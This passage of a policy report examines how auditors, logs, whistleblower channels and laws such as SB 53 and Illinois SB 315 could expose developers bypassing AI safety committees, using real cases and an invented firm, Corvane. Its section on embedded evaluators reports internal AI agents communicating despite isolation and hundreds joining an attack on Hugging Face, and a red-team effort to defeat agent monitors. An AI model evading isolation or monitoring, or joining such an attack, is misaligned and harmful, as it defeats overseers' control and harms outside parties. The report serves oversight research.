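| Committee minutes and decisions | The committee approved Tern on 2 March for 50 testers, with the filter on |
| Access log | The telephone company got access on 20 March |
| Server and billing records | Heavy traffic and a large invoice, even if nobody logged the grant |
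| Contracts with partners | The price, the start date and the number of subscribers Corvane agreed to serve |
| Private interviews | Who switched the filter off, and what the director told the engineers |

The auditor should get these records directly from the systems and people that produce them. For example, the billing system is a better source for a list of customers than a spreadsheet prepared by the sales department. Contracts matter most when a partner holds the model weights, because Corvane's servers would then show no traffic.

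Interviews work best if the auditor chooses the interviewees and no managers attend. Even then, staff may hold back. SB 53's list of people employees can safely report to does not mention outside auditors, and the dispute over OpenAI's firing of Tomek Korbak, who was its technical contact for METR, may make employees at other companies more hesitant to speak frankly to an outsider.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors do as financial auditors do and draw adverse conclusions when a company, without adequate justification, refuses to hand over what they ask for. This recommendation suits approvals well. If Corvane can't produce a committee decision that covers the telephone company, the auditor should report the approval as missing, regardless of what the director remembers.

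### How many grants of access to check

Software can compare every grant in an access log with the committee's approvals, but a person has to check whether the entries are true by reading the contract, looking at the traffic and perhaps talking to the engineer. At half a day per grant, checking 400 grants would take 200 working days, so auditors will usually check a sample.

Suppose a developer made 400 grants in a year and 4 of them had no approval. If the auditor picks 40 at random, the chance of missing all four is:

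(360/400) × (359/399) × (358/398) × (357/397) ≈ 0.655

The auditor therefore has about a 34% chance of finding at least one unapproved grant. A sample of 200 raises this to about 94%, but takes 100 days instead of 20. A clean sample also doesn't rule out a larger number of unapproved grants. If 27 of the 400 grants were unapproved, a random sample of 40 would still miss all of them about one time in 20.

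The auditor can do better by starting with the riskiest grants, such as those with more than 1,000 users, a safeguard switched off or the word "pilot" in the description. If 30 of the 400 meet one of these tests, checking them all takes 15 days and is certain to include a case like the telephone company's if its entry is honest. A director who falsely logged 50 users and a working filter would escape this check. A smaller random sample is still worth checking, because an evader can't predict what will be in it.

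Checking the log cannot reveal unapproved grants that are missing from it, even if the auditor checks all 400 entries. The auditor has to find another list that the evader did not control, perhaps of customers who paid or accounts that used the servers, then draw a sample from it and look for each one in the log. If the four hidden customers are among 400 that paid, a sample of 40 again has about a 34% chance of including at least one.

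### How deep an audit can go

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of frontier developers. The higher the level, the less the auditor takes the company's word for. They didn't design the levels with vetoes in mind, but the levels differ greatly in what they would reveal about Corvane:

| Level | Access that bears on approvals | Would it reveal Tern's pilot? |
| --- | --- | --- |
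| 1, limited | Written statements by the company and a few interviews, typically over several weeks | Probably not |
| 2, moderate | Records of decisions, release checklists and interviews across departments, over months | Yes, if the auditor happens to examine that release |
| 3, high | Authority to examine any decision, and continuous access to relevant internal messages, over years | Very likely |
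| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Yes, even if executives tried to hide it |

They roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. A million dollars is half of what Corvane earned from the telephone company, but at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any developer above SB 53's threshold.

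Two errors they warn about could easily hide an evasion. In "portfolio blindness", the auditor examines a well-run flagship product while a riskier model runs elsewhere, perhaps as a preview for one partner. In "configuration drift", the auditor's finding goes out of date because someone later changed a setting, such as a filter. Either error could make an auditor miss Tern's pilot.

The second level comes close to what is needed. Brundage and colleagues give "the release gate was followed for this deployment" as an example of what an auditor might conclude at this level. But the auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving them, which is a problem when the question is whether an executive lied about an approval.

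In January 2026, the third level looked very difficult and the fourth infeasible, largely because nobody had a good technical way to prove, for example, that a company had not secretly trained another model. Checking approvals is much easier because it mostly requires documents, invoices and interviews, and an experienced accountant could do much of it. A developer could therefore give auditors third-level access to its release decisions now, without waiting for the technology that the rest of the level requires.

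### Illinois will require audits, and California will license auditors

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). A large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's rules on safety frameworks, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor.

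Those rules require a developer to publish and implement a framework that covers internal governance, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. An auditor who found that Corvane had broken a published promise to get its committee's approval should therefore report a failure to comply. If the framework said only that the committee "can review" releases, as OpenAI's does, the auditor might have nothing to report.

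The law firm DLA Piper (2026) writes that the auditor gets all necessary materials and must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. A decision by the safety committee would seem necessary to any audit of release decisions, but a developer might argue that the minutes of the discussion are not.

A yearly audit is slow. If Corvane's auditor came every January, the pilot that began on 20 March could run for more than nine months before the auditor examined it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, which also go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to Carahsoft, a government technology supplier.

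California considered a similar duty. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amending SB 53 to require large developers to undergo yearly third-party audits of compliance with their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final act does not require them.

In September 2026 California passed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 lets outside bodies that assess AI systems ask the state to designate them as independent verification organisations if they show expertise, independence and documented methods. Kalkar and colleagues point out that developers don't have to hire one. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. The laws may make it easier to find a competent auditor, but Corvane could lawfully carry on without one. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment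 paper led by Scott Singer, concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

Congress has considered mandatory audits but has not passed any. A bipartisan bill from July 2026, which Kalkar and colleagues call the FRONTIER AI Act, would require licensed outside bodies to verify that large developers are controlling catastrophic risks every six months, twice as often as Illinois requires. An assessor could do this thoroughly by testing models and safeguards without ever asking about a committee. A federal rule could also replace the Illinois audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state must designate federal audit requirements that are at least substantially equivalent to its own, and that developers can then comply with those instead. Whether developers would still face an audit of approvals would depend on how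 strictly Illinois judged equivalence.

### The EU can already demand documents

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that a developer must keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, officials or independent experts can evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient or if serious risks need investigating. A developer that refuses or gives misleading answers can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

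The power to demand documents is more useful against veto evasion than the power to test models. If a developer had told the AI Office that it releases models only after a committee approves them, officials could ask for the committee's decision on a particular model, and a false answer would be expensive. But they would need some reason to ask, because the two articles don't set up regular audits. The EU's code of practice calls for independent outsiders, but the relevant passage, quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), is about evaluating models.

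### What OpenAI agreed with two attorneys general

OpenAI's 2025 agreements with California and Delaware come closest to outside supervision of a specific safety veto. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of both states not to object to its restructuring, and in return it made promises about its Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires OpenAI's nonprofit and its for-profit company to make a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. They must promptly send the attorney general the contract and any material amendments, so he should have the definition of this right, which OpenAI has not published.

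The nonprofit must also notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority. Delaware gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). These clauses make it hard to abolish the veto quietly, but they don't help against evasion, which leaves the committee's authority formally intact.

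The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, has the right to observe, but neither state does. He may attend every meeting of the for-profit company's board and its committees. He also receives everything regularly sent to its directors and anything else they get about safety and security. This largely closes the gap in SB 53's anonymous reporting channel, because employee reports that the company must share with its directors should now reach him too. His right doesn't cover information that management keeps from the directors.

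California's attorney general can meet senior people from OpenAI every quarter and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. OpenAI must provide "timely information about its operations" for these meetings. He could ask for a list of recent releases and the SSC's decision on each, though the agreement does not specifically entitle him to either.

California's attorney general has stronger rights over corporate transactions. OpenAI must give him 21 days' notice before a change of control, a change of mission, certain changes to its charter or a move of its headquarters out of California. He can then demand information and hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. He can't charge OpenAI for a review of whether its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) approved the latest model.

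No clause in the agreement gives the attorney general a right to see the committee's minutes or audit its approvals. If he suspected an evasion, he could ask OpenAI about it at a meeting or issue a subpoena, though the current dispute over the Hugging Face subpoena suggests that subpoenas can be slow. Proof would still help him, because he could ask a San Francisco court to enforce the agreement.

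### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Amodei, who made the promise first, described this access as a way to verify that developers follow their stated safety practices.

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about and so could not have included in its own reports, however honest it was.

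The second was the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, and METR published findings in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that around 700 had joined the attack. Not For Private Gain gives the same figures.

Charnock and colleagues describe serious limits on that work. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Without the underlying data, an investigator has trouble telling whether anything is missing, as does an auditor who has only the developer's own log.

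The investigation was also about what the agents did, so it did not establish what OpenAI's managers had decided or who had approved it. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed a server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed such evaluations on 7 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. A compliance auditor would have asked who made those two decisions, whether any rule required someone else's consent, and whether anybody told the SSC. The auditor might have been able to answer these questions within a week, using the minutes and a few interviews.

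It is uncertain whether the new embedded evaluators will ask such questions. Charnock and colleagues recommend that they begin by examining how companies monitor and restrict internal agents, and whether models behave as intended. Those are sensible priorities after the events of 2026, but none of them covers release approvals. An evaluator working in the building might still hear about an unapproved pilot by accident, as Tasha McCauley heard about the India test. The companies could make such discoveries less dependent on chance by giving evaluators the list of approvals and the access log.

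The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is vaguer. President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. This combination could work well against evasion if the auditor checked releases against the committee's decisions and reported to the committee. But the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company could appoint an auditor and withhold the committee's minutes from it without breaking any law.

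### Who chooses the auditor, and who reads the report

Illinois bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer, according to Carahsoft's summary, but the developer still hires them. An auditor with no shares in Corvane may still want next year's fee. Brundage and colleagues write that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, and that making the fee independent of the result is not enough. They suggest that audit firms avoid depending heavily on one client. Other industries often cap one client's share of a firm's fees at 10% or 15%, which may be hard to meet with only a handful of frontier developers.

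The best evidence on this comes from audits of factory pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

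The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from taking the choice of auditor away from the factories. A second inspector can also remeasure a chimney's emissions more easily than repeat an interview. Still, the effect was large, and a fund for AI audits would be simple to set up if every large developer had to pay into it. Kalkar and colleagues also consider ways to separate those who pay from those who evaluate.

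Who can dismiss the auditor matters as much as who hires it. If Corvane's chief executive could end the audit when the auditor asked about the telephone company, the auditor would have a reason not to ask. US listed companies must disclose publicly, within four business days, that their financial auditor has resigned or been dismissed. A similar rule for auditors of AI companies would at least alert regulators that something might be wrong.

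An auditor's findings can also get stuck inside the company. Charnock and colleagues propose that a senior employee responsible for safety review the findings, and that serious or unresolved concerns go to a body such as the SSC. That is a reasonable process for a weakness in monitoring but a bad one for a bypassed veto, because the senior employee may have approved the release or may answer to the person who did. The auditor should report any missing approval to the committee and management at the same time, without letting management edit the report first.

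The safety committee could go further and hire the auditor itself. At US listed companies, a committee of independent directors appoints, pays and oversees the financial auditor, a rule Congress introduced in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. A safety committee has an interest in learning that somebody bypassed it, though its members may also be embarrassed that they failed to notice.

OpenAI's SSC may already have a way to do this. The California agreement requires the for-profit company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. The SSC could therefore ask for the access log, the billing records and a few employees to help an outside auditor compare those records with the SSC's decisions. But the request might need approval from directors with divided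 loyalties. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found that everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the board of the company that would be audited.

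## Which of these rules would have caught the documented cases?

No AI law now in force would clearly have exposed any of the three alleged evasions of the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), even if it had existed in 2022. California's SB 53 would not have applied, because GPT-4 was too small and OpenAI's revenue was too low. The law would do somewhat better at exposing the same behavior today by a company it covers, and a good access log, which no law requires, would do better still.

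### Applying today's law as it stands

OpenAI has never published how many operations it used to train GPT-4, but outside researchers estimate about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of SB 53's threshold. GPT-4 Turbo may have come closer, because later fine-tuning also counts toward the threshold. But reaching it would have taken five times as many operations as GPT-4, which seems unlikely for a cheaper model that OpenAI announced eight months after GPT-4.

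OpenAI was also far below the act's $500 million revenue threshold. For a release in November 2023, the relevant year is 2022, when OpenAI reportedly took in about $28 million. Affiliates' revenue counts too, and Microsoft's was close to $200 billion a year. But the California Legislature defined affiliates by control, and OpenAI's directors could fire Sam Altman without Microsoft's consent, so a court would probably have left Microsoft's revenue out.

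Skipping the DSB also wouldn't have violated any published framework. OpenAI's first safety plan came out in December 2023, after all three cases, and its current frameworks don't mention the DSB. Both companies had described the board in papers for the UK summit of 1 and 2 November 2023, days before OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo. But the papers left out the capability threshold, so outsiders couldn't have used them to show that a particular model needed approval.

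The EU sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and GPT-4 would have met that threshold. But the rule would not have helped with users in India, because developers generally have duties to the AI Office only if they offer the model in Europe.

Of the incidents examined here, only the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, which arose after the act took effect, falls squarely under SB 53.

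A covered company could therefore repeat the India test today with a model of GPT-4's size and not have to publish a transparency report. The act's whistleblower section is slightly broader. It refers to "foundation models" and sets no minimum computing power, so a safety employee at a frontier developer could report a catastrophic danger from a smaller model, though rude replies from a search chatbot would not qualify.

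### The same conduct by a company the law covers

The verdicts below assume that a developer above both thresholds did the same things today with a model above 10^26 operations. For published reports, incident reports and the whistleblower channel, they assume current Californian law. For the log, the register and the audit, they assume the designs described in earlier sections, with a yearly audit that checks approvals.

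"Likely" means the rule would probably have revealed the problem to someone independent of the people responsible. "Possible" means it could easily have done so or failed to. Delays are counted from the first outside use or, for the features, from when users could first have had them. One column describes an invented case, because none of the three known cases involves an altered review document. In the GPT-5.3-Codex column, the problem is an alleged breach of a published framework, since there is no sign that anyone bypassed a committee.

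| Rule | India test | GPT-4 features | GPT-4 Turbo exemption | Altered test results (invented) | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access log checked against approvals | Likely, if the partner must report its users; up to 5 weeks | Likely, if each feature has its own entry; 1 day | Likely, if an exemption needs a named author; before launch | Unlikely, because the release matches its approval | Unlikely, because no approval is known to be missing |
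| Release register | Possible, if it lists codenames; about 3 months | Possible, if it covers new features; on release | Likely, if it covers exemptions; by launch | Unlikely, because the entry looks correct | Possible, if it gives the basis for release; on release |
| Published reports | Possible, if the test counts as deployment; at handover | Unlikely, because they needn't mention approvals | Unlikely, because they needn't mention exemptions | Possible, if the testers read them; on release | Likely, and it happened; 5 days |
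| Incident reports | Unlikely without an injury | Unlikely without an injury | Unlikely without an injury | Unlikely until serious harm occurs | Unlikely unless the model deceives its developer |
| Whistleblower channel | Possible, if the developer's staff speak up; about 3 months | Possible, if someone knows both the claim and the decision; about 3 months | Likely, if the misled executive reports it; about 3 months | Likely, if the testers see the final document; about 3 months | Possible, if staff reject the company's reading; about 3 months |
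| Yearly audit | Possible, if it reaches the partner's records; up to a year | Likely, if the auditor sees the committee's decisions; up to a year | Likely, if the auditor asks for the exemption in writing; up to a year | Likely, if the auditor gets the original results; up to a year | Likely, if the auditor checks each promised safeguard; up to a year |

The three-month delay for the whistleblower channel applies only if directors receive updates at regular intervals. A company that sent them updates on 1 January and 30 June would still comply with SB 53, so a whistleblower's report made on 2 January could wait almost six months to reach them.

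### The India test

OpenAI could have logged that it gave GPT-4 to Microsoft. That entry would have looked normal, since Microsoft was its closest partner and, as Microsoft wrote in 2023, OpenAI was developing its models on Microsoft's supercomputers. Microsoft would have had to log the entry that mattered, which was that people in India were using the model through Bing.

Whether the rule would have caught this case therefore depends on the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. If Microsoft had to report new groups of users every month, the DSB would have seen the entry within about five weeks. OpenAI's independent directors may have waited most of a year. A contract that required the report before any new use would have been better, because the board could then have objected in time.

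OpenAI's own staff could also have made the entry, since they reportedly advised against the test. People who knew about the test and let it pass might not have logged it either, but writing "Bing users in India, from November" is much easier than accusing a partner of breaking the rules. If OpenAI had named one person to log Microsoft's use of its models, that person would later have had to explain why the entry was missing.

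It also matters who receives the report of an exception. The DSB is a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, so a report sent only to its members would have gone partly to Microsoft, the company that ran the test. Nobody has said publicly whether Microsoft's members knew about the test. Sending a copy to OpenAI's directors would have avoided the problem.

Whether OpenAI would have owed a transparency report depends on why it gave Microsoft the model. SB 53 doesn't count providing a model as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate that model. In a statement quoted by Semafor, Microsoft said its chat tests in India had "helped to inform our work with the new Bing preview". That sounds like improving a search product rather than evaluating GPT-4, although the statement referred to tests of "earlier models". The act also tells courts to construe it liberally. A court would probably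 call the India test a deployment, but a careful lawyer could argue the opposite.

OpenAI would have had a strong reason to take the lawyer's side, because a report published in November 2022 would have revealed GPT-4 about four months before its launch. If the company had claimed the exception for testing, no report would have appeared, and no outsider would have known there was a claim to dispute.

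Even a detailed report might have left out the test in India. In 2023, Microsoft used Bing Chat as its example of careful risk management, describing extensive adversarial testing before the product's "limited release preview" and listing gradual release among its safeguards. That passage doesn't mention that people in India had already been using a version of the chatbot.

A public register might have helped, but slowly. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* complained in February 2023 that Microsoft had tested Sydney in public the previous November and that no one had noticed. The technology press therefore took about three months to notice a chatbot that ordinary users could talk to. By then reporters were asking Microsoft about Sydney, and a register that listed the codename would have let them check the company's answer against a dated entry.

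The whistleblower channel could have worked because OpenAI's staff knew. A report in late November 2022 would have reached the directors by the end of March 2023. Microsoft's employees would have had less protection. The Institute for Law & AI points out that these provisions cover only people whose employment contracts fall under California law, and Microsoft is based in Washington State.

Even five weeks may have been too slow. thezvi argues that the test plausibly had permanent effects on all later models, because transcripts of Sydney's behaviour entered their training data. That is speculative, but a committee can't withdraw conversations that users have already posted online.

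### The GPT-4 features

Altman allegedly said that the DSB had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. A director with access to the DSB's approval records could have checked this in minutes. Toner had to request the paperwork, and nobody has said how long that took.

No public report could have been as fast, because it would have come out with GPT-4 in March 2023, some months after the statement. It would have described the model as a whole, and SB 53 doesn't require the developer to disclose who approved what.

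However, the approval record would not have shown whether the unapproved features reached users. An access log would have shown this only if it recorded each new feature as a separate event. A log that recorded only new recipients would have missed features turned on for existing customers.

This case arguably shouldn't count, because OpenAI may have held the features back. If it did, the log would have correctly shown no exception.

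The record might also have been less clear than Toner's account suggests. If the DSB had approved two of the features "subject to further testing", Altman could have cited that decision to call them approved, and Toner could have cited it to call them unapproved. The "likely" verdict depends on the record containing dated decisions that state their conditions.

Employees were badly placed to report this case. Those who attended the DSB knew what it had decided but may not have heard what Altman told the directors, and the directors had not seen the decision. Someone had to compare his statement with the decision, and an automatic comparison is more dependable than relying on a director's curiosity.

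### The GPT-4 Turbo exemption

A duty to register exemptions would probably have exposed or prevented the false assurance that Mira Murati described under oath, because Jason Kwon, the general counsel, could have corrected any entry that cited his department.

The strongest reason to doubt this verdict is that Altman could have registered an exemption in his own name, arguing that GPT-4 Turbo was a cheaper version of a model the DSB had already reviewed. Even thezvi, who thinks Altman's conduct justified his firing, wrote that the decision to skip the board was "not crazy" and objected to the alleged lie about the lawyers. A registered exemption would have let the model ship without review, but the DSB would have known the reason and could have contested it openly.

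OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo at a public event on 6 November 2023, so the DSB's members almost certainly knew about the release. They needed to know whether the model should have come to them first and who had decided that it shouldn't, and a transparency report would have included neither fact.

The whistleblower channel would have been slower than what actually happened. If Murati had filed a report on the day of the announcement, OpenAI could lawfully have waited until 31 December to share it with the directors, or until the end of March if it had already sent them that quarter's reports. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the directors voted to fire Altman on 16 November, based partly on screenshots Ilya Sutskever had received informally.

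A formal report, made under a law that forbids retaliation, might still have given the directors evidence that was easier to cite. According to thezvi's account of Keach Hagey's reporting, they refused to explain the firing largely to protect Murati as their source, and their silence helped turn her and the staff against them. A formal report would not have kept her anonymous, though, because anyone who knew about the conversation would have known who was in it.

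Senior people may also be reluctant to use such a channel. thezvi writes that when Murati complained about Altman's management, Altman brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until Murati said she wouldn't share her feedback with the board. Harrison Dupré reports that she later answered "yes" under oath when lawyers asked whether Altman had undermined her as chief technology officer. A reader who gives this evidence more weight than the screenshots could reasonably lower the verdict from "likely" to "possible".

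### If someone altered the test results

Suppose Corvane's committee refuses any model that scores above 50 on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. Tern scores 62, but a manager changes the figure to 41 before the committee meets. On 2 March the members approve the model for 50 testers, and Corvane then gives it to exactly 50 testers with the filter on. The log, the register and the approval record all match, so none of them reveals that the score was changed.

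If Corvane's software saves every draft with its author and time, anyone who checks can see that someone changed 62 to 41. But somebody has to check, and the manager can avoid leaving a trace by typing 41 into the first draft. It is safer for software to compare the figure in the committee's copy with the one in the testing system, which it could do on the morning the document goes out.

Letting the original reviewers contact the committee directly would probably alert it to problems more often. Corvane could send the final document to the employee who ran the test and give her the committee members' address. She would remember that the original figure was 62. She would also notice if someone had deleted her warning that the test was too easy, which a comparison of scores would miss. This measure would fail if she had altered the figure herself, had left the company or was afraid of the manager.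 Both measures take little effort and are worth having together, since her message would prompt the inquiry and the saved versions would prove who made the change.

SB 53 requires very little of this. A developer that blacks out part of a published document must keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later read what was hidden. The duty doesn't cover earlier drafts or the copy the committee read.

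Publication might also help, because Corvane would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it eventually released Tern to customers. If the summary said that Tern had scored below the danger threshold, the tester could see it was false. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 protects, for the first time, employees who report misleading company statements like this to the authorities. By then, however, the committee would have been relying on the false figure since March.

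### GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's framework with its system card because both were published, and publication can do little more in this case. An access log would not have prompted the group's complaint, because nobody has suggested that the release lacked an approval.

Publication let outsiders argue about the evidence within a week, but whether it caught anything is debatable. If OpenAI's interpretation is right, it produced a false alarm, and if the Midas Project is right, it exposed a breach that had no consequences.

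An auditor could have gone further. OpenAI says its internal experts agreed that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The auditor could have checked the date of that judgement to see whether they reached it before the release or after the complaint, and asked whether the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) saw it.

### Which rules work best together

Judged by the five questions, a single rule is rarely enough. Incident-reporting rules cover none of the documented cases, so adding them to another rule would gain almost nothing here. Published reports usually create a record that independent people can read, but the record doesn't show whether an approval was missing. The whistleblower channel reaches the directors if an employee recognises the problem and dares to report it. Audits do well on every question except speed.

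The access log and the audit make the best pair. In each of the table's five columns, at least one of them is likely to expose the problem. The log works quickly but depends on the honesty of the people who fill it in. An auditor takes longer but can look for customers who are missing from the log. To use invented numbers, if the log caught 70% of evasions and the audit 50%, and they failed independently, together they would catch 85%. If one executive could corrupt both, the figure might be no higher than 70%. That gap is a good reason to have the committee hire the auditor.

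Someone who cares more about speed could fairly prefer the log and a direct line to the committee. Together they would catch the three real cases and the altered results, mostly within days, and cost far less than an audit. They would be weak against a release that only two or three loyal people knew about, because perhaps none of those people would log or report it.

Several of the rules fail without other records or commitments. A log reveals little without approval records, and a register reveals little without written exemptions. California's whistleblower protection and the Illinois audit both depend on what the company commits to in its framework, so wording such as "may review" weakens both.

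Legislators in places that already have a law like SB 53 could strengthen both by requiring each framework to name whoever must approve a release. Skipping that person would then be a violation that employees could report, auditors would have to check for, and the attorney general could seek a penalty for. This would need one more line in the statute and no new agency. The requirement would not itself reveal a bypass, though, so a quiet pilot could still go unnoticed unless the company kept a log.

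All six rules would probably miss a version of the India test in which the partner never asked the developer for advice and ran the trial privately with one customer of its own. The developer's servers would record no traffic, its accountants would see no payment, and none of its employees would know. Nobody would check a register, because members of the public couldn't use the model. The developer's auditor would find nothing, because the partner would hold the evidence. Only the partner's own staff, or an audit right that extends to the partner, could reveal the test.

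A purely spoken deception is nearly as hard to detect. If a manager falsely tells the committee in a meeting that the tests went well, and the written results are too technical for the members to follow, no document is false and every release matches its approval. The tester could correct the manager if the committee invited her to the meeting.

### How far to trust these verdicts

Even if the log would have exposed all three cases, three are too few to show that it would catch most evasions. A rule that catches only 37% of evasions would still catch all three about one time in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The true uncertainty is larger, because all three cases came to light when somebody talked. Rules that rely on people noticing and talking will do better on such cases than on evasions that nobody noticed.

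The verdicts also depend on disputed facts. If Microsoft ran the India test over OpenAI's objections, the result depends mostly on Microsoft's honesty. If Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, allowed the test, as Hagey reports, he could have authorised the log entry himself, and the result would depend on whether the exception went to the directors without passing through him. For GPT-4 Turbo, Murati says the DSB did review the model. If she is right, the attempt to avoid review had already failed by the time the rules would have caught it.

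Hindsight also makes the rules look better, because they were built around the same cases they are being tested on. The register described earlier lists codenames because Sydney had one, and the log requires a named author for each exemption because of what Murati said about the lawyers. The next evasion may depend on a detail that the rules don't require anyone to record.

Finally, people who know about a rule behave differently. An executive who expects to sign for an exemption will not casually say that the lawyers approved it. They might submit the model after all, persuade a cooperative lawyer to write the opinion first, or get the threshold raised so the model no longer needs approval. A partner that has to report its users might describe them all as evaluators. So a log would probably catch a smaller share of future evasions than of past ones.

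The log could still prevent more violations than it catches. If Microsoft had known in 2022 that the DSB would see an entry for India within weeks, it might have asked for approval first. The board could then have agreed, or asked for more testing, and the log would have recorded an ordinary approved release.
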